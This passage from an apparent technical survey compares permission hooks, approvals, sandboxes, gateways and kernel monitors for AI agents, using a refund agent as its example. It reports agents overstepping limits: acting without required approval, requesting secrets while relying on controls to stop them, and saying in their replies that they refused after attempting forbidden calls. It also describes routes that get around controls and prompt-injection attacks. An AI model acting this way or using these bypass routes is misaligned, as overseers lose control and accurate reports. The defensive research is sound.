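1. hooks
2. rules that deny calls
3. rules that require approval
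4. the current permission mode
5. rules that allow calls
6. a final function, `canUseTool`, in which the application can ask a person or decide for itself

Suppose the shop puts its $500 check in `canUseTool` and also adds the refund tool to the allowed list to avoid needless prompts. The SDK then approves every refund at step 5, and the check never runs. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning about this combination but doesn't stop it. A check in a hook would still work, because hooks run first and their denials apply in every mode.

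The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents on OpenAI's models, has checks called guardrails that stop a run when they find a problem. An input guardrail examines the user's message and runs only for the first agent in a workflow. By default, it starts at the same time as the model and its tool calls, so the support desk agent could issue a refund before the guardrail has finished checking the ticket. OpenAI recommends making the agent wait for the guardrail when starting early would be too costly or risky. Tool guardrails suit the refund ceiling better because they run on every call to a custom function tool.

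OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails package. By default, if a check can't execute, for example because of a mistyped model name, the package continues the run and reports that the check found nothing. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although security engineers usually use that term for the opposite behavior. A stricter mode raises an error instead.

### Pausing for a person

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a model can request a sensitive action such as cancelling an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. If nobody answers, the order is not cancelled. For applications with nobody available to answer, the Claude Agent SDK has a mode that denies requests that would otherwise prompt for approval.

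LangGraph, LangChain's software for running agents, has a similar pause. However, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that it stops only one branch of the agent's work. Other calls the agent started at the same time can still run while the supervisor decides.

### Filters and traces after the call

In the Claude Agent SDK, a hook that runs after a tool call can replace the result before the model reads it. The hook runs too late to prevent a refund, but it can limit which data reaches the model. For example, if the agent searches past complaints about a kettle, the hook could remove other customers' names and addresses. If the hook times out, the SDK keeps the original result, so the model may read that personal data.

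A trace only records what the agent did. The SDK lets a logging hook signal the agent to continue without waiting for the hook to finish. If that hook fails, the refund still goes through, but the shop loses the record of it.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that sits between an agent and its tool servers, combines several of these controls. It was in public preview in April 2026. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and checks each call against a policy, which developers can write in Cedar or other languages. It also inspects each result before the agent receives it. Its log records every attempted call, the decision and the outcome. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so editing an old entry leaves a mismatch. According to Microsoft, the toolkit works with more than 20 frameworks, including LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK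 and Google's Agent Development Kit. For now it evaluates each call separately, so, like a plain Cedar rule, it would miss a second $300 refund on the same ticket.

### The operating-system sandbox

The controls described so far depend on the tool call accurately describing what will happen. A sandbox instead restricts which files and network addresses a running program can reach, regardless of what the call contains. Claude Code's sandbox, which uses features of macOS and Linux, by default lets a command read most files on the computer but write only to the current project folder and contact only approved internet domains. These restrictions also apply to any program the command starts, so the agent can't avoid them by writing a script.

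Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 describes some large exceptions to the sandbox. The developer has to turn it on. It covers shell commands but not the tools that read and edit files, which depend on the ordinary permission rules. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's permission. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. A setting makes this a hard failure instead.

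The shop could use a sandbox to stop its agent from contacting anything except the mail and payment services. The sandbox wouldn't enforce the refund ceiling, though. It checks only the name of the site and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so it would allow a $5,000 refund as well as a $120 one.

| Control | Can it block? | Default | If the check fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK: hook before a call | Yes | No hook until the developer adds one | A crash sends the call to the other permission checks; a timeout blocks it |
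| Claude Code: sandbox | Yes, for shell commands | Off | Commands run without it, after a warning |
| OpenAI Agents SDK: approval | Yes | Developer chooses the tools | The run stays paused |
| OpenAI: guardrails | Yes, but sometimes too late | Input guardrails start alongside the model and its tool calls | In the separate Guardrails package, the run continues |
| LangGraph: approval pause | Yes, for its own branch | Developer chooses where to pause | The branch stays paused |
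| Microsoft's toolkit: policy check | Yes | Checks each call that passes through it | Microsoft's announcement doesn't specify |

### Eleven coding agents

Coding agents need strong controls because they can usually run shell commands, and their developers have mostly built these controls themselves. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems as of July 2026, about four million lines. Ten are coding agents, and the eleventh, OpenClaw, connects an agent to messaging channels. None runs on LangChain, LangGraph or another general-purpose framework.

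The systems differ most in whether they isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. Codex, OpenHands and Gemini CLI have substantial built-in sandboxing. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, and Mini-SWE-Agent can run inside one of several existing ones. Hermes provides no isolation on the user's own machine but can run commands in containers or on other computers. The remaining five, Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw, have no built-in sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode, each with more than half a million lines of code, disproved an earlier edition's suggestion that larger systems were more likely to have a sandbox.

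Codex and OpenCode have nearly opposite defaults. OpenAI's Codex has four layers of control:

- Written rules allow a command, forbid it or require approval. A rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex tests when it loads the rule.
- Hooks let the user's own code block an action. Codex took most of their names from Claude Code.
- A second model can review a command that would otherwise need the user's approval. If it times out or gives a malformed answer, Codex doesn't run the command.
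- A sandbox limits the files and network connections available to the command.

By default, OpenCode lets the agent do anything inside the project folder, but it asks the user before the agent leaves that folder or reads `.env` files, which often contain passwords, and when the agent seems stuck in a loop. It has no sandbox and no list of dangerous commands. If instructions in a malicious file led the agent to upload the project's source code to a stranger, OpenCode would apparently run the upload without asking. Codex's sandbox can block network access, in which case the upload would fail unless a rule or a person had allowed the connection.

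OpenCode parses each command and, when the user chooses "always allow", limits that permission to a pattern. For example, a user who always allows a Git commit also allows later commits, but not every Git command. A newer version of OpenCode's permission engine, which exists alongside the current one, denies by default.

Barbaste and colleagues describe these designs but don't test them, so developers can't use the study to determine which agent causes less damage. It does show that two popular agents can treat the same command differently under default settings. It also shows that other teams have considered what happens when a check fails. OpenHands combines the assessments of several risk checkers and treats the action as high risk if one breaks.

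### What users can control

Developers choose these settings, but the people whose files and mail an agent handles may want different limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, including Progent, FORGE and Prudentia, and identifies three common aims. Twelve systems are designed to save users effort, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them. Eleven define policies formally so that software can analyse them. Twelve enforce policies without relying on a model's judgement, either through ordinary code or by asking the user. No system fully achieves all three aims. Prudentia comes close, but its users must make many decisions.

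Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Eleven have formal policies, but none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct. FORGE's guarantee, for example, covers its design, so a bug in the code could still break it.

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. These tended either to prompt the user constantly or to let a model decide, with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. They found no permission settings in agent mode, which works through a browser on a remote computer. In that mode, ChatGPT opened Gmail without approval, which it couldn't do in chat mode.

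The Claude chatbot has a "Needs approval" setting, which a user would reasonably expect to make it ask every time. With this setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the call record showed that no approval was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but users could prevent such decisions only by blocking the tool completely. Codex also has a model that can approve actions, but it is off by default and users can see the setting.

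The commercial agents were better than most of the research systems at letting users change earlier permission decisions, with some exceptions. Once Claude Cowork had access to a folder in a session, for example, the user couldn't revoke it in the app. Michael and Roesner could observe only the behavior of the five products, which are closed source, and companies change such products often.

### When a pause does not stop everything

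Approvals are the most common control in these products, but an approval may hold back only the action that requires it while other actions from the same step go ahead. For example, the shop's agent might decide in one step to refund $700 for an espresso machine and to email the customer that the money is on its way. Only the refund needs approval. The run pauses, but by the time the supervisor has checked the order and rejected the refund, the email has already gone out.

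Khan calls this a sibling leak. The framework runs the two calls in parallel, and the approval suspends only its own branch. To find out how common the problem is, Khan wrote small test workflows for six frameworks, using plain functions and no language model. Each function wrote a log entry when a real tool would have sent an email or moved money. Khan defined failure in advance, so each test either passed or failed.

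All five frameworks that offer approval before a tool call had the leak. The sixth, CrewAI, collects feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no approval pause to test.

| Framework | Another call runs during the pause | Earlier action repeats after approval | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
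| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No pause before calls | Not tested | Yes | No |

LangGraph can repeat an action after an approval because it reruns the paused step from the beginning. If that step emails a customer and then asks a supervisor for approval, the customer gets the email twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK avoid the repetition by saving finished work.

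In the Python frameworks, the cancellation failures occurred when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested this. CrewAI's timeout result is weaker than the table suggests, because CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished. OpenAI's SDK rejects a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the limitation before running the agent.

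Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to see which actions run during an approval pause. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. A LangGraph developer can therefore prevent the problem by placing every action that should wait in a later step, so that the shop, for example, sends its email only after the refund.

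It is debatable whether these failures are bugs. LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that everything stops. But a developer who requires approval only for refunds hasn't specified that the email should wait. Khan claims only that operators expect more than the frameworks provide.

#### How often models trigger the leak

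The leak occurs only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan chose three tasks that were likely to produce such requests and ran each one 100 times on each of four models in LangGraph. An action ran despite the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek.

The test set-up partly determined this result. Khan counted a run when the model requested the sensitive action together with harmless lookups. The test workflow put the approval on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so every such request produced a leak. If a developer attaches the approval to the sensitive tool itself, only the lookups should run during the pause, and they do little harm. The danger arises when the same step includes two actions with real consequences, like the refund and the email.

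That case was rarer in ordinary work. Khan examined 431 turns from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer service benchmark used to test FORGE. GPT-4o combined two consequential actions in 9 of the 52 turns where it took any, and Claude never did. But on five tasks that naturally call for two such actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. So the risk depends heavily on the task. These models are now old, and newer ones may request more or fewer actions in parallel.

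Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 from users who had run into related failures. Six concerned repeated actions and two concerned cancellation. The other five involved parallel approvals, but none described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding. Users might not notice when that happens, so the reports don't establish how often it does.

#### The proposed repair

Khan argues that a framework has three options when an approval and another action share a step. It can make the other action wait, which gives up some parallel work. It can let the action run without waiting, which is the leak. Or it can have a component admit or block every action just before it takes effect. This component tracks the pause and doesn't depend on the order in which the framework runs actions.

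Khan's SoundGate, a small program separate from the agent framework, takes the third option. A wrapper around each tool sends it the run's identity, a key for the action and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate holds actions that need approval until someone decides, and it continues to refuse any that a person has rejected. It also refuses anything from a cancelled run and repeats of any action it has already released. The shop could include the order number in the key for refunds, so that a step that runs twice would refund the customer only once.

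When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no action bypassed the pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each action. Khan also analyzed a model of the gate's central logic using computer-checked proofs and exhaustive searches, and tested the real program against that model. These checks found two bugs, one of which mixed up actions from different runs that had the same key.

SoundGate would not fix the shop's problem automatically. It immediately releases any action that doesn't need approval, so the shop would have to mark the email as needing approval as well. The shop would also have to wrap every tool, because any tool a developer forgets to wrap bypasses the gate. Khan therefore also tested operating-system restrictions that let a tool's process connect only to the gate. With those in place, an unwrapped tool fails with a network error, which somebody is likely to notice.

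### Inside the agent's process or outside it

SoundGate is a separate program, whereas a hook usually runs inside the application. Developers disagree about how much this matters. An in-process check is easy to add because the developer only has to install a library and write a function. The function can also read application data, such as which user is logged in and which ticket is open. But it shares a trust boundary with the rest of the application, so other code in the same process may be able to change or bypass it.

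*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises current products, noting that Microsoft describes its own toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation" and that the policy engine runs in the same process as the agents. The paper also objects that hooks are optional and inspect only a tool's arguments. If a tool starts another program, that program can do things that don't appear in the arguments. The proposed AgentKernel would be a mandatory layer between agents and everything they access, and would compare what a tool call was supposed to do with the requests its programs actually make to the operating system.

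Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) present *Agentao*, a runtime that developers embed in their own application. The model proposes actions, and the runtime checks permissions, asks for confirmation where needed and records the outcome. They argue that the application should keep control over who authorises an action and should be able to reconstruct what happened. They say that Agentao gives no formal safety guarantee and still depends on secure tools and careful deployment.

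Pi, one of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has no built-in sandbox. Its makers argue in the documentation that a partial sandbox inside the process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users can add isolation through extensions, one of which runs commands in a small virtual machine.

Operating-system controls also have limits, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The operating system treats a file write the same way whether the text came from the user or an attacker, and it can't determine whether a network request refunds the right customer. Their design therefore adds a layer that interprets tool calls and uses the operating system only as a fallback. The practical disagreement is thus about whether the check that interprets the action can safely run in the same process as the agent.

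A model that can only request three tools can't edit the code that checks those requests, but an agent with a shell may be able to change the settings that restrict it. Two of the coding agents guard against this. Codex makes its configuration folder read-only even when the surrounding project is writable. Hermes reads the setting that turns off its prompts only at startup, so a malicious add-on can't turn them off later.

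The shop's agent has no shell, so an in-process hook could enforce the refund ceiling whatever the model requests. The hook wouldn't protect against a compromised library in the application, which could take the payment key and call the payment service directly. A separate gateway could prevent that if it alone held the key, but the shop would then have to run another service and decide what happens to refunds when the gateway is down.

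## Which actions does a control never see?

A control can check only the actions that pass through it. If a compromised library calls the payment service directly with the shop's key, for example, a hook on the refund tool never runs, so it can neither block nor log the refund. A log without violations therefore doesn't prove that none occurred.

Gaps like this also arise without an attacker. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover its file tools, and the University of Vermont notes in its guidance that a control on those tools doesn't automatically cover the shell. A developer who blocks the file-reading tool from opening a password file still has to consider every shell command that could open it.

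### Fifteen paths and eight placements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to list every route by which an agent's decision can lead to an effect. They found 15, which they call action paths. They then considered eight placements for a control, ranging from no control to the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles requests for files, network connections and new processes.

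For each path and placement, they worked out which of three outcomes an action would have. An action is "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point, "bypassed" if it crosses none and nothing else blocks it, and "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it. For example, if the shop sends refund calls through a gateway, the gateway checks them. The compromised library's request bypasses the gateway unless a firewall blocks every connection that doesn't go through the gateway. Some outcomes also depend on how the developer connects the parts.

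| Placement | Paths always checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same gateway, other outbound connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Same again, local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Framework's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Framework's checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
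| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A plain gateway checks only one path, and many tool calls never reach it. Frameworks often start a tool server on the same computer and exchange messages with it locally. The framework's own permission checks cover those calls too, as well as functions that run inside the framework and programs that a tool call launches. A control in the kernel could check almost everything. The exception is a function that works only in memory, since it makes no system calls.

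Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel:

- A tool's code can work directly with files or the network from inside the framework's process.
- Code can contact another program on the same computer, which acts on the request or passes it on.
- The agent can hand a job to a scheduler or similar service, which runs it later.
- A program that the agent started can keep running after the tool call has ended.
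- A tool server can send a request back to the framework, for example to have the model write something.

In the fourth case, the framework checks the command that starts the program but not what the program does later. A scheduled job is hard to control even at the kernel level, because the scheduler runs it outside the agent's process tree. Toyoda and colleagues therefore mark that path as conditional for the kernel.

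Adding more controls below the kernel doesn't help with these five. Let $C_F$ be the set of paths that the framework always checks and $C_G$ the set that the most thorough gateway placement always checks. The gateway's three paths are among the framework's five, so

$$C_G \subseteq C_F \quad\text{and}\quad C_F \cup C_G = C_F.$$

With both controls, the shop could still compare refund amounts, because the framework can identify which conversation a refund came from and the gateway receives the request as it was sent. A gateway with a firewall would also block a sixth path, direct network connections. A suitable set-up might cover four more, such as work that the agent delegates to another agent, but the same five would remain uncovered.

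For the first of the five, Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example, but a developer can block calls to those tools with Anthropic's ordinary permission rules. The "bypassed" verdict seems to apply only to what a tool's code does after the framework approves the call.

The list of 15 paths may also be incomplete. The team drew it up with two AI models, each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's, and there is no proof that these are the only ones.

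### What the runs measured

To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight placements and ran the same 15 actions on each. Their software replayed the actions through the coding agent Pi, without a language model. Before each run, it sent an action that the policy had to deny and continued only after the control had refused and logged it. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have appeared to miss every action.

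A separate sensor recorded kernel activity, and the team compared this record with the control's own log. If the log listed an action as denied, they checked the kernel record for traces of that action before accepting that it had been blocked.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, some over HTTP and some to a local server. The other eight were direct network connections, file writes, program launches and attempts to access credentials. The plain gateway in Microsoft's toolkit checked only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking other outbound connections prevented the two direct network actions. The framework's permission checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. Adding a gateway left the same eight unchecked.

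The kernel control also let eight of the 15 actions through unchecked, including all seven tool calls and one network message. It checked the other seven, allowing six and killing one newly launched program. The framework checked seven different actions, so together the two controls would have checked 14 of the 15, although the team didn't run them together.

Toyoda and colleagues say that the runs confirmed their analysis. That is generous for the kernel control, since their table lists it as checking both kinds of tool call and the real product checked neither. They treat 13 paths as the most that a control in that position could check. A product can reach that maximum only if it has a hook for every channel, and this one did not. It also loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they tried.

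The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: the two kinds of tool call, direct operations by code in the framework's process, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths come from reasoning about the designs. Of the five paths that bypass everything below the kernel, the team tested only the first. The team repeated only the plain gateway run with a second framework, OpenClaw, and got identical counts, which suggests that the placement matters more than the framework.

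#### Effects inside a tool

The kernel control in these runs was ActPlane, which enforces rules such as "run the tests before committing code". In *ActPlane*, its developers Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had tested it on a different kind of action. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and generated 114 recorded runs that each broke one. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three controls that checked tool calls, one of which used Fides's labels, detected 34% to 40%. Those three detected almost nothing when the forbidden effect happened inside a program with a harmless-looking name.

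ActPlane worked well on the programs that a tool call starts, but in guardscope's runs it missed the tool calls themselves. Its developers report that, of 106 workplace tasks in which an unprotected agent did something unsafe, ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78. The 28 cases it couldn't stop included harmful messages, harmful text inside files, and changes made within another service, such as a database.

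A malicious tool can exploit the same gap. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent tools that did what their descriptions promised but also carried out an attack. For example, one tool checked the format of a code change and also deleted a system file. Nothing in the conversation revealed this, because the call and its result both looked normal. Two existing defences that examined only the prompt or the tool calls let all 85 of these attacks through. AgentBouncer, which intercepts requests to the operating system before they take effect, let 7% through.

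#### The last point on the route

None of these controls runs inside an external service. When the shop's agent issues a refund, the kernel on the shop's server handles an encrypted connection, and the payment company's computers move the money. Every refund goes through the payment service, so a limit there, such as Stripe's approval rule for refunds above a chosen amount, would also cover refunds made through the compromised library, if the rule applies to the key the library has taken.

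For actions with no such common endpoint, the developer has to block the routes around SoundGate on the shop's own computers. Khan considers a program that scans an application's source code for tools that bypass SoundGate. It can find direct calls to known functions, but not functions that the application selects while running or calls inside other companies' libraries. Restricting each tool's network access is more reliable, but it covers only actions that use the network. Preventing an agent from causing harm through local files or shared memory requires further restrictions.

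### One file read at four levels

A control in the kernel could check the most paths but has the least information about what each action means. Toyoda and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reads the file `/data/r.txt`.

| Placement | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|
| Gateway | The request sent to the tool server: tool `read_file`, file `/data/r.txt`, plus transport headers |
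| Framework | Tool `read_file`, file `/data/r.txt`, and the turn of the conversation |
| Policy engine in the process | The argument `/data/r.txt`, without the tool's name or the session |
| Kernel | Process p, started by process q, asks to open `/data/r.txt` |

If the file holds one customer's order history, a check in the framework can look up the open ticket and refuse the read if the ticket concerns someone else. A control that relies only on the kernel record can't do this, because the record doesn't show which ticket the agent is working on, or even whether the request came from the agent. A backup program on the same server would produce a similar record.

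Ordinary commands also generate a lot of kernel activity that has little to do with their purpose. For instance, listing the files in a folder can make the system open its list of user accounts to look up the owners' names. In Joos and Pradel's attack tests, denials of this harmless request made up 79% of AgentBouncer's mistaken blocks. The listing still worked, but it showed a number in place of each name.

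Having a model judge every request is impractical because there are so many. AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per coding task. Fixed rules and saved decisions settled all but about eight, which a model judged. Joos and Pradel estimate that without those shortcuts, the model calls for each task would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours.

AgentBouncer gives the model the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for it as context. A kernel request to open a network connection contains only an address and a port, so installing a software package can look the same as sending stolen data. AgentBouncer therefore also forces all traffic through a proxy that decrypts it and reads the web address and contents.

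*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined the two levels for monitoring. It recorded an agent's exchanges with its model and the agent's activity in the kernel, then matched the two by timing, by which process had started which, and by names that appeared in both. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a list of user accounts to a stranger. AgentSight merged the attack's 521 events into 37, and a second model flagged them as inconsistent with the agent's task. This was a single demonstration, and AgentSight didn't block the attack.

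### Checked, but wrongly decided

Coverage measures whether a control evaluates an action, not whether its decision is correct. The false claim about a broken kettle counts as checked, and so would a $5,000 refund allowed by a rule whose limit had an extra zero by mistake. Toyoda and colleagues make the same distinction and didn't test whether the controls' decisions were correct.

AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.4% to 10.6%. The remaining 36 attacks succeeded even though AgentBouncer had mediated their requests. Most consisted of steps that were not clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Of the 20 attacks that added malicious code to a file the shell runs at startup, 5 succeeded. The input to the model that judged these requests included which file the agent would change but not what it would write there. In two further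 cases, the model had approved a whole folder earlier in the run, so AgentBouncer allowed a later request without consulting the model again.

A control may also check a command that differs slightly from the one that runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from six developers' everyday work on Windows. Claude Code's shell tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. A hook that inspects the command before it is altered approves text that differs from what the computer runs. The study looked at accidental failures, so its figures don't show how often a permission check would have decided differently about the altered command.

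An action's format can change the verdict even when the action stays the same. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran (2026) rewrote structured tool calls from AgentDojo and another benchmark as shell commands with the same effect. Five models built to judge agents' actions then assessed both versions. On AgentDojo, four of the five blocked harmless actions more often in the shell version, by 21 to 47 percentage points, while the fifth model's rate didn't change. Converting the commands back into structured calls before the models judged them removed the difference. A coverage test would have given both versions the same score because the models evaluated every action.

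### One policy at four interception points

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested whether a policy means the same thing at each point when a developer places controls at several. The test used Oathpost, a control with a single decision service that applies one policy to requests from four pieces of software: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's code, a gateway for MCP servers, a proxy on the network and a hook in a coding agent. Shaw also built Oathpost, and the test requests were artificial, so the results may not apply to other systems.

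Shaw used 1,540 requests, with the wrapper's results as the baseline. The gateway could carry 345 of them without changing their meaning, the proxy 1,173 and the hook 347. In all of these 1,865 comparisons, the decision, reasons and log entry matched the wrapper's.

A point couldn't carry some requests because they contained information it had no way to pass on. For example, a web request has no field for the chain of people and agents on whose behalf it is sent. For the gateway and the hook, most of the missing cases resulted from how Shaw configured the tests, not from the products themselves.

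Missing information can still weaken a policy in use. If the decision service doesn't receive a call's network destination, it marks any rule about destinations as not applicable and allows the call unless another rule forbids it, even if the policy lists the only permitted destinations. If the shop wrote such a list but its gateway didn't report destinations, the list would provide no protection, though the log would show that the rule hadn't applied.

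Comparing decisions can also miss a broken control. Shaw altered the gateway, proxy and hook so that they dropped a call's arguments before asking for a decision. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, because no rule that affected the outcome used the missing values. These faults showed up only when the tests compared the request each component sent with the original. In the shop, a fault that lost the order number might go unnoticed until someone wrote a rule about order numbers.

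The tests found one defect, in the hook. Five requests contained extremely large whole numbers. The other three points passed these requests to the decision service, which denied them. The hook first measured each request's size with a library that couldn't process such large numbers. When the library returned an error, the hook treated the request as too big and never sent it to the decision service.

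A setting for calls that receive no decision determined what happened next. If it was set to refuse them, the hook blocked the call but left no record of a decision. By default, Oathpost lets such calls continue, even in enforce mode, so the hook gave the coding agent no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. Shaw demonstrated this with the hook alone and a stand-in for the decision service. With a real coding agent, the agent's own permission settings would determine whether the call ran.

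## What changes when a control moves from recording to blocking?

Suppose the shop runs its refund policy in observe mode for a month, and the log shows that the agent broke the policy on 40 of 2,000 tickets. Nothing stopped those refunds, so the developer switches to enforce mode. The log is a good guide to how many tickets will now involve a denial, but it doesn't help much in predicting how those tickets will end.

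Until the control first denies a call, the model reads the same text in both modes. If the agent requests a $700 refund on its sixth call, all six calls are the same in both modes, apart from the randomness in the model's output. In observe mode, the money then goes out, the agent emails the customer and the ticket closes. In enforce mode, the agent reads a denial and has to do something else, and a month of observe-mode logs contains no example of what it does next.

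The share of runs with at least one denial should therefore stay the same when the control moves from observe mode to enforce mode. This assumes that the tickets stay similar, that the control does nothing except deny calls, and that the agent doesn't remember denials from earlier tickets. The total number of denials and the share of tickets the agent resolves may change.

### Six models in three modes

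In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira ran the same scenarios with no control, in observe mode and in enforce mode. They tested six models in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. The scenarios covered six regulated areas: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each area, the model had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records containing planted personal data.

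In each area, seven scenarios contained requests for something the policy forbade, often with a trick such as a false persona, and two contained legitimate requests. Cartagena and Teixeira combined these with three system prompts and two ways of wording the request, and ran each combination three times, which produced 17,420 usable runs.

The paper's main measure was whether the model attempted any forbidden call, scored before the control decided whether to block it. The rate of such attempts differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between no control and observe mode for any model, which is within chance. This is expected, because the model could read the same information in both conditions.

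The largest difference between no control and enforce mode was 4.5 points, which could also be due to chance. With about 252 runs per group, the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that blocking had no detectable deterrent effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

But this measure was unlikely to show a deterrent effect. A run counts as unsafe from the first forbidden attempt, and the model learns about the control only when that attempt fails. Until then, enforce mode differs only in stripping personal data from the results of permitted calls. A model that gave up after one denial would get the same score as one that tried nine more times. A test of deterrence would have to count attempts after the first denial, or tell the model beforehand that a control is active.

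Enforce mode reduced leaks of personal data. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a leak when a model attempted a forbidden call and its reply contained planted personal data. With a neutral prompt, the leak rate fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and up to 31 for GLM. The reductions were smaller, 2 to 13 points, when the prompt already stressed safety. Because enforce mode both blocks calls and strips data from results, the test can't show how much of the reduction came from blocking alone.

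### Is it enough to tell the model?

The three system prompts allow a comparison between enforcement and instruction. The neutral prompt told the model to use the tools to help the user. The safety prompt also told it to check that each action was authorized and not to access sensitive data without permission. The third prompt encouraged it to call tools freely. The table gives the share of runs with at least one forbidden attempt, across all three modes, excluding the legitimate requests.

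| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |

The safety prompt helped every model, GPT-5.2 most of all, so a safety prompt is worth writing. But the models still made many forbidden attempts with it, and a developer who switches models can't assume the same prompt will work as well on the new one.

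Claude's rates are low partly because it rarely used tools. With the neutral prompt, it called no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. When they did use tools, all six models attempted something forbidden in 76% to 89% of runs. DeepSeek's odd result in the last column has a similar cause, since it made about half as many calls when the prompt encouraged it to make more.

A model's reply to the user is also a poor sign of what it has done. Even with the safety prompt, in 219 runs a model attempted the forbidden call and then refused the request in its final reply.

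In one run, Claude recognized that the user was trying to manipulate it and decided not to go along. It still requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The run was in enforce mode, so the control blocked the requests. In observe mode, the tools would have returned the secrets. If models often reason this way, a tool that accepts every call is more dangerous than it looks, because the model may assume that a control behind the tool is checking permissions.

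Policy text in a prompt can make compliance worse. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that plan responses to security incidents and found that adding the same policy text raised the share of Claude's runs with a violation from 36% to 87%, but lowered GPT's from 54% to 47%.

#### Choosing a broader tool than necessary

An agent can also use more access than it needs while staying within its permissions. The shop might give its agent one tool that reads a single customer's record and another that exports the whole customer table. The agent could use either to answer a question about Ana's order.

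*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The team counted how often a model used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

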